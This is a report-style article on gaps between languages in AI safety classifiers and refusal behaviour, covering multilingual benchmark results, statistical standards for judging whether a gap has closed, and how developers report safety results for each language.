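An English classifier can't catch errors introduced when the answer is later translated into Tigrinya. The service could translate the Tigrinya text back into English and check the result too. Nigatu and colleagues cite earlier research in which this helped physicians spot critical errors. But it adds another translation and can still miss errors.

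### Classifiers trained on many languages

A multilingual safety classifier avoids run-time translation by reading the original text. Two of the best known are PolyGuard, which covers 17 languages, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which covers 119. However, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports that the multilingual data used to build both relies substantially on machine-translated English safety data.

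PolyGuard's developers also published PolyGuardPrompts, a test set of about 29,000 pairs of requests and answers. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which introduces a rival classifier, the test set comes from WildGuardMix, an English safety collection. Lemofouet and colleagues add that it combines translations with real multilingual conversations, and that people verified the translations. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) describes the human checking as only partial.

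Results on such tests usually come as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are really harmful) with recall (the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A classifier with 95% precision and 50% recall has an F1 score of 66%, and so does one with 50% precision and 95% recall. The first misses half of the harmful texts, while half of the texts the second blocks are harmless. A buyer therefore can't tell from F1 alone which problem to expect.

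On PolyGuardPrompts, both PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard appear to perform well in every language. *HaloGuard 1.0* and *PGuard* (2026), which both present rival classifiers, report similar F1 scores for the 7-billion-parameter version of PolyGuard, 87.1% and, on requests, 86.9%. For answers, *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports that PolyGuard scores 77.7% in English and 74.0% on average, while the largest Qwen3Guard at its strict setting scores 78.4% in English and 77.6% on average. *CultureGuard* (2025) also reports only a small drop for PolyGuard on one test, from 87.5 in English to 83.5 in Thai and 83.0 in Hindi.

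The scores are believable because they come from PolyGuard's rivals, who have no reason to inflate them. But PolyGuard was trained on data from the same project as the test, and a classifier trained on translated English requests should do well on more of them. The test can't show whether PolyGuard recognises what a Thai speaker would write, or a danger that the English collection leaves out. In one case described by Lemofouet and colleagues, the developers of LionGuard 2, a classifier for Singapore, found that adding naively translated training data made it worse.

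### Tests in Southeast Asia and Africa

Tasawong and colleagues tested 20 systems, both specialised classifiers and general chat models, in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. They used three kinds of request:

- **General:** requests from English safety tests, which people corrected after machine translation and could make ruder or more natural.
- **Native-written:** safe and unsafe requests that local people wrote about 1,338 cultural topics.
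- **Taboo:** requests for misleading or harmful content about things one should not do in a particular country, which the researchers wrote in English and had professionals translate.

The table shows how well four systems classify requests, with results for the Southeast Asian languages averaged. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all possible thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 100, and one that guesses at random scores the percentage of requests that are harmful. Llama Guard is Meta's classifier and ShieldGemma is Google's.

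| System | General, English | General, local | Native-written, English | Native-written, local | Taboo, English | Taboo, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 92.3 | 98.9 | 98.1 | 65.2 | 59.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 93.9 | 90.4 | 97.3 | 95.7 | 56.7 | 47.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 92.6 | 84.6 | 94.6 | 84.7 | 46.0 | 32.4 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 86.0 | 83.2 | 97.2 | 95.3 | 52.2 | 55.7 |

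On each kind of request, the 20 systems scored an average of 5 to 6 points lower in the local languages than in English, and they did worst in Tamil and Burmese. Scores seem to have dropped far more from general to taboo requests. In English, Llama Guard 3 scored 93.9 on general requests but 56.7 on taboo ones. Translating requests into English would do little to fix this larger drop.

Some of that drop comes from the measure, because fewer of the taboo requests counted as harmful, and even a classifier that only guessed would score lower on them. Most systems did better on the native-written requests than on the general ones, so local subjects aren't always difficult. The difficulty seems to be judging whether something breaks a local norm when the wording isn't obviously hostile.

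Local people don't always agree on what speech is acceptable. When Tasawong and colleagues asked annotators about criticism of the Thai royal family, some called it safe and others unsafe. Insulting the family has legal consequences in Thailand, but criticising it is not in itself illegal. The researchers labelled such cases "sensitive" and counted them as safe in requests but harmful in answers. A classifier trained on those labels could let a user ask a political question and then block the answer. Native annotators add local knowledge to the training data, but someone still has to decide whose view the classifier should enforce.

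The results are worse for African languages. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers, including PolyGuard, in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Grok 3 generated scenarios for each country, on topics such as local ethnic tensions and access to healthcare, and wrote two safe and two unsafe requests for each scenario. Three native speakers labelled every request, and others corrected the machine translations.

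Nearly half of the classifiers had an F1 score of 53.1% or less. Since about half of the requests were unsafe, tossing a coin would score about 50%. General chat models did better than the specialised classifiers. The test is hard because it pairs safe and unsafe requests about the same scenario, so a classifier that reacts only to the subject will give them the same label. A model wrote the requests in English, so the test does not cover how people in these countries write.

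Azime and colleagues also found that the systems that were better at recognising unsafe requests often had larger gaps in performance between English and the African languages. A classifier that performs close to chance in every language will have little or no gap, so a small gap doesn't mean that a classifier works well. For the better systems, a large gap suggests that translating requests into English before filtering them could help. Lemofouet and colleagues cite research on toxic language by Bell and colleagues (2025), which found that for most low-resource languages, translating a text into English and then classifying it worked better than using multilingual classifiers.

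The alternative is to train classifiers on local data. Azime and colleagues used their own data to train small classifiers that performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger. *SEA-Guard* (2026) introduces a classifier trained on culturally specific examples in eight languages used in Southeast Asia, including English, because translated data often leave out local food, traditions and history.

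### Harmless speech flagged as harmful

A classifier that misses harm in a language may also block its speakers' harmless messages. Sabadin and colleagues measured both errors in 11 languages with HateCheck and its multilingual successor, test sets with examples written or checked by native-speaking experts. The harmless examples resemble hate speech. They include quoting an insult to condemn it, swearing without hostility, and mentioning a minority. The hateful examples contain no slurs or swear words.

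| Language | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60.7% | 0.7% | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| Spanish | 63.5% | 4.3% | 30.5% | 9.3% |
| Polish | 63.9% | 2.9% | 31.1% | 18.6% |
| Arabic | 69.0% | 15.9% | 28.7% | 63.4% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 56.7% | 40.0% | 19.9% | 77.1% |

PolyGuard missed little hate in most languages, but it flagged more than half of the harmless examples in every language. Qwen3Guard flagged far fewer harmless examples but missed more hate. Both classifiers flagged the fewest harmless examples in romanised Hindi but also missed the most hate there, so a report that gave only the harmless examples flagged would make it look like the best-served language.

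Changing the threshold wouldn't solve the problem in Arabic or romanised Hindi. The chance that PolyGuard ranks a random hateful example above a random harmless one is 87% in English, but only 59% in Arabic and 54% in romanised Hindi. Guessing would give 50%. Qwen3Guard's figures are almost the same. A stricter threshold would catch more hate, but would also block nearly as large a share of the harmless messages. Qwen3Guard also has a middle label, "controversial". When Sabadin and colleagues counted that label as a flag too, the smallest version of the classifier flagged 78% to 85% of the harmless examples in ten of the languages.

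Larger models didn't help much with Arabic or romanised Hindi either. In the other nine languages, the average chance of a correct ranking rose from 65% for the smallest Qwen3Guard to 81% for the 8-billion-parameter version, but it rose only from 55% to 59% in Arabic and stayed at 54% in romanised Hindi. PolyGuard's 17 languages include Arabic and Hindi, though many Hindi speakers type it in Latin letters. The fact that a developer lists a language is therefore weak evidence that the classifier works for the people who write in it.

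The two classifiers were built to judge requests to a chatbot, not to moderate hate speech, so their error rates in normal use may be much lower. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a company whose business is detecting online harm. But the differences between languages are harder to dismiss, because each classifier had the same task in every language. Native speakers who labelled the same examples reached a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless examples) of 86% in Arabic and 92% in romanised Hindi, so the examples were clear enough to judge.

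## Deciding whether a gap has closed

A developer who has retrained a model or added a classifier can tell whether the gap between languages has closed only if they have defined what counts as closed and their test is large enough to detect a remaining gap.

### Three possible standards

The developer could aim for equal scores in every language, equal rates of serious error, or a minimum level in every supported language. The invented figures below show how often a model gives harmful help when someone asks for it.

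| | English | Swahili | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 2% | 14% | 12 points |
| After change A | 2% | 5% | 3 points |
| After change B | 14% | 14% | 0 points |

Only change B produces equal scores, and it does so by making English worse without helping anyone who speaks Swahili. Philosophers call this levelling down and raise it as an objection to equality. A developer could level down by accident, for example by replacing a large set of English refusals with a smaller multilingual one. A report that a gap has closed therefore needs to include the English score from before the change.

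Requiring equal scores also treats all errors alike. A model might answer 10 of 100 medical questions wrongly in both English and Tigrinya, but give wrong dates in English and wrong drugs in Tigrinya. Requiring equal rates of serious error would reveal this difference. However, someone has to decide which errors are serious, and because such errors are rare, the test needs many more questions to find them. A useless model can also do well by this standard, as Aya-23-8B did in Somali.

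If closing a gap means reaching a minimum level in each language, making English worse never helps a developer pass. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) recommend reporting a model's lowest score across languages as well as its average. They illustrate this with older harmlessness scores, out of 100, for four early models in ten languages.

| Model | English | Average | Lowest |
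|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.0 | 85.6 | 62.6 (Bengali) |
| PaLM 2 | 89.7 | 82.2 | 70.1 (Japanese) |
| Llama 2 | 85.4 | 77.5 | 63.5 (Hindi) |
| Vicuna | 94.0 | 69.3 | 18.4 (Bengali) |

ChatGPT has the best average score, but PaLM 2 has the best minimum, which is a model's score in its worst language. Vicuna beats PaLM 2 in English but is dangerous in Bengali. Llama 2 has no scores for Arabic or Bengali, so its minimum covers only eight languages and may make it look better than it is. A developer could raise a model's minimum by dropping its worst language from the list of supported ones, even though the model would still reply to people who write in that language.

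A minimum also allows English scores to rise further above the others once every language has passed. Schlaepfer argues that the advantage people gain from better AI systems accumulates, so the gap widens the longer it exists. A developer who adopts a minimum would have to raise it as the English scores improve.

The right standard also depends on who chooses the language. A mother asking about her child's fever uses the language she knows, but someone seeking harmful help can translate the request into any language, so the model's weakest language matters most. For harmful requests, the minimum should cover every language the model can understand, whether or not the developer supports it. For ordinary questions, a minimum in the supported languages is reasonable, as long as English does not get worse.

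### Where limited effort does the most good

Developers can't make models perform to a high standard in thousands of languages at once. Schlaepfer says it is hardly practical to demand more investment in all of them, and wants governments to agree on criteria for identifying which languages would bring the most benefit to the most people.

The case for starting with widely spoken languages is that a small improvement in one can help more people than a large improvement in a language with few speakers. Tamil has about 85 million speakers and Icelandic about 370,000. If every speaker asked one question, a rise in accuracy of two percentage points would produce 1.7 million more correct answers in Tamil, while a rise of 20 points would produce 74,000 more in Icelandic.

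By this calculation, Icelandic might never get attention, however bad the models' answers in it were. The number of speakers is also a poor measure of need. Many Icelanders can switch to English, while a farmer who speaks only Kinyarwanda has no alternative. A better measure would count the people who want to use a model in a language and speak no other language in which it works well. It would also include speakers of related languages, since training one model to refuse harmful requests in Czech also made it safer in Polish and Slovak. Schlaepfer similarly suggests pooling needs and resources across borders.

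The number of people who need a language is a much weaker reason to prioritize it for safeguards than for answer quality, since an attacker doesn't need to speak the language. A developer could reasonably bring safeguards up to the minimum in every language first, and then prioritize work on answer quality by how many people need each language.

### What 75 prompts can show

A small test of Llama-3.1-8B shows what a few dozen prompts per language can and cannot establish. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* drew 100 requests from HarmBench, an English collection of harmful requests, and translated them into five languages. It then dropped 25 requests for copyrighted text because they measured ability rather than safety. The model reproduced English song lyrics but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba. The remaining 75 consisted of 50 standard requests and 25 contextual ones,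 which came with background text. The table shows how many replies a safety classifier labelled unsafe.

| Language | Standard (of 50) | Contextual (of 25) | Total (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The English result does not mean that the model is never unsafe in English. If its true rate of unsafe replies is *p*, the chance of getting 75 safe replies in a row is

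(1 − *p*)⁷⁵

A model with a true failure rate of 1% would get through 75 prompts without a failure 47% of the time, and a model with a rate of 2% would do so 22% of the time. The chance falls to 5% at a failure rate of 3.9%, so by the usual 95% standard, 75 prompts without a failure can rule out only rates above about 4%. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives approximately this limit. Ruling out a rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 prompts without a failure, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000.

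The classifier labelled 35 of the 375 non-English replies unsafe (9.3%), and none of the 75 English ones. If language made no difference, the 35 unsafe labels would fall at random among all 450 replies, and the chance that none would land on an English reply would be 0.13%. The study reports this result from a Fisher exact test.

That calculation treats the 375 replies as independent, but they come from the same 75 requests in five languages, and a request that gets an unsafe reply in Hindi may well get one in Bengali too. At the extreme, the same seven or so requests would fail in all five languages, so English and the other languages would differ on only those seven. If language made no difference, each would be equally likely to fail in English or in the other languages, and the chance that all seven would fail only in the other languages is 1 in 2⁷, or 0.8%. Even under this assumption,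 the difference between English and the other five languages as a group would be unlikely to arise by chance.

The results for individual languages are much less certain. The true rate could be from about 3% to 15% in Tagalog and from 5% to 20% in Swahili. Only three replies separate these two languages, so the test can't show which is less safe. Even the difference between Tagalog and English is doubtful. Five requests would all favour the same language 6% of the time by chance, and testing five languages made such a result more likely to appear in at least one of them.

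More prompts would not solve every problem. By its own account, the study is an existence proof and can't separate the effects of poor translation, classifier errors, too little pretraining text and cultural framing. To check translation, it kept only requests on which two translation systems roughly agreed, and the rates changed by at most 2.4 points. It has no such check on the classifier, a small model with 1 billion parameters. If the classifier wrongly flagged 9% of safe replies in the other languages and none in English, those errors alone would produce the whole difference. To check the classifier, native speakers could read all 35 flagged replies in an afternoon, along with a sample of those it labelled safe.

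The study also argues that its rates are a lower bound, because English-centred classifiers do worse when requests are fully adapted to African languages. The rates are a lower bound only if the unsafe replies the classifier missed outnumber the safe replies it marked as unsafe, which nobody checked.

The 9.3% also can't show that the gap has narrowed. The study contrasts it with the 79% that earlier researchers measured on GPT-4 in 2023, and describes the drop as consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training. But the two figures come from different models and tests, so they could differ this much even if no developer had improved anything.

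### When no difference is not enough

Suppose a developer trains the same model on Swahili refusals and repeats the test. The model now gives unsafe replies to 2 of the 75 Swahili requests and still none of the English ones. The difference could easily be chance, but the true Swahili rate could still be as high as 9%, about what the five languages averaged before the training, so it would be premature to announce that the gap has closed.

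The developer should instead decide beforehand how large a remaining gap would be acceptable, and then show that the true gap is smaller. With *n* prompts per language and failure rates of *p*₁ and *p*₂, the margin of error for the gap is roughly

2 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*)

If both rates are 2%, the margin of error is 4.6 points with 75 prompts per language and 2 points with 400. To show that a gap is below 2 points, a developer therefore needs at least 400 prompts per language, and more if the measured gap isn't exactly zero.

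### Comparing a model before and after a change

A fair comparison has to rule out other reasons why the scores might have changed. A developer can use this checklist:

- Keep the prompts, translations, settings and grader the same. If someone corrects a translation, run both versions of the model again.
- Run every prompt several times.
- Have native speakers check the translations and a sample of replies in each language, without telling them which version of the model wrote which reply.
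- Include harmless requests, some of which closely resemble the harmful ones.
- Test general ability, and check that the model still replies in the user's language.
- Test languages that were not in the training data, as well as new prompts in those that were.

Using the same requests before and after training also makes the test more sensitive. Suppose a model gives unsafe replies to 30 of 300 Swahili requests before training and to 18 afterwards. If these were two separate sets of requests, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. If they were the same requests, the developer could count how many changed in each direction. If 16 went from unsafe to safe and 4 from safe to unsafe, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The four that got worse are also worth reading, because they may have something in common. If the developer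 tests several models on the same requests, an item response model can help show which requests are unusually hard in Swahili.

Repeated runs help less than the number of replies suggests. For *n* prompts with *k* runs each, the standard error of the failure rate is

√(*B*/*n* + *W*/(*nk*))

where *B* is the variance between prompts and *W* is the variance between replies to the same prompt. Imagine a test of 75 prompts in which a fifth of the prompts fail half the time and the rest never fail. The failure rate is 10%, *B* is 0.04 and *W* is 0.05. One run gives a margin of error of about 6.9 points, and ten runs reduce it to 4.9. Even an unlimited number of runs could not get it below 4.6, because there are still only 75 prompts. After a few runs, new prompts are usually a better use of the money.

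Caroline Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* summarises advice from Anthropic that covers several of the same points. Anthropic warns that refusal can itself be a failure. A model that declines every message about suicide would score well on a simple refusal test but leave people in a crisis without help.

Anthropic also recommends testing long conversations, because people often get harmful information by escalating gradually. Conversation length could matter for language gaps too. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* cites MM-ART, an automated test that found up to 195% more failures in long conversations in other languages than in single English requests. Because that comparison changes both language and conversation length, it can't show how much each contributes. A developer would need to test long and short conversations in both English and the other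 language.

Even a careful comparison covers only the harms it tests for. The same study compares this problem to one with pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on people with light skin. The devices passed their tests, but later research found that they missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. A Hausa test made of translated English requests could likewise show no gap while missing local dangers, however often the developer repeats it.

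### What developers report

Users and regulators can't judge a gap unless developers publish results for each language. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 top-ranked models on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard that came with a system report. Of these, 20 supported many languages, but only 5 reports described safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) in more than one language.

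Anthropic's system cards cover several languages. The refusal tests in the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 use requests on 16 policy areas in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Anthropic reports how often replies to harmful requests did not help with the harm, and how often the model refused harmless requests. The table compares models running without special instructions, as a software developer might use them, with the same models on Claude.ai, where Anthropic adds its own instructions.

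| Model | Safe replies to harmful requests, no instructions | Safe replies to harmful requests, Claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, no instructions | Harmless requests refused, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

Each figure combines all seven languages. Fable 5.1 failed on 5.33% of harmful requests without instructions. If every language had the same number of requests, it could have failed on 5.33% in each language, or on 3% in six of them and about 19% in the seventh. There is no evidence of such an outlier. *Section 8*, an online summary of the card for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports "minimal" differences across the seven languages, but that word doesn't give their size, and readers can't check it against the combined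 rates.

The choice of languages is a bigger limitation. None of the seven is low-resource, so even separate results for each would not show how the model behaves in Yoruba or Khmer. Anthropic already publishes exam scores for Yoruba, Swahili and Bengali, which makes the absence of these languages from the refusal tests more noticeable.

Anthropic explains its results by topic. It attributes most of Fable 5.1's shortfall compared with Opus 5 to requests about illegal substances, where the model tended to refuse the explicit request but then gave related practical details in order to reduce harm. Explaining the results by language too would show whether Hindi speakers got such details more often than English speakers.

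The cards also show why a before-and-after comparison needs an unchanged test. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, an older model, Claude Fable 5, gave safe replies to 98.51% of harmful requests on Claude.ai. In the September card, the same model's rate is 99.54%, so its failure rate appears to have fallen by more than two thirds in six weeks. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates of its evaluations. Someone who compared the older model's July score with a newer model's September score could mistake a change in the test for an improvement in safety. It is better to compare scores within one card, because Anthropic lists the older models' updated results beside the new ones.

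Governments could push developers to publish more. Before the United Nations held its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, Schlaepfer proposed that developers be required to document which languages their products cover, and that testing before release include checks for weaknesses in particular languages. Public bodies could also make investment in local languages a condition of government contracts or of access to national broadcasters' archives. These are only proposals, and Schlaepfer notes that the Dialogue was not a place to negotiate such arrangements. Publishing refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts in each language, with the number of prompts, would take a developer little extra work if it already runs the tests.

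### How much safety research covers only English

Academic research has not made up for the lack of published results. Yong and colleagues searched the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main academic body for research on language technology, for papers from 2020 to 2024 whose abstracts contained "safe" or "safety". They collected nearly 300, discarded the 28% that were off topic, and sorted the rest by the languages studied.

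| Year | English only | Other or several languages | Share on English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 73% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 85% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 76% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 77% |

Of 218 papers, 169 (78%) studied only English. Yong and colleagues describe the gap as growing, which is true of the number of papers, since English-only papers outnumbered the others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. But their share hardly changed between 2023 and 2024, because both groups more than quadrupled. The count stops before 2025, and researchers have published many multilingual safety studies since then.

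The true imbalance in those years may well have been larger, because Yong and colleagues chose conferences they expected to be more linguistically diverse than the big machine-learning conferences. The imbalance they found was greatest in papers on alignment and on attacks against safeguards, the subjects most relevant to refusals. Half of the English-only papers did not name the language studied, so a reader could easily take their results to apply to every language.

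Papers that went beyond English often gave each language little attention. Researchers studied English nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the next most studied language, and they usually covered languages such as Swahili and Telugu as part of a large group. Afrikaans appeared in a single paper, along with about 30 other languages. A developer who improved a model's safeguards in Afrikaans would have found almost no earlier results in this literature for comparison.
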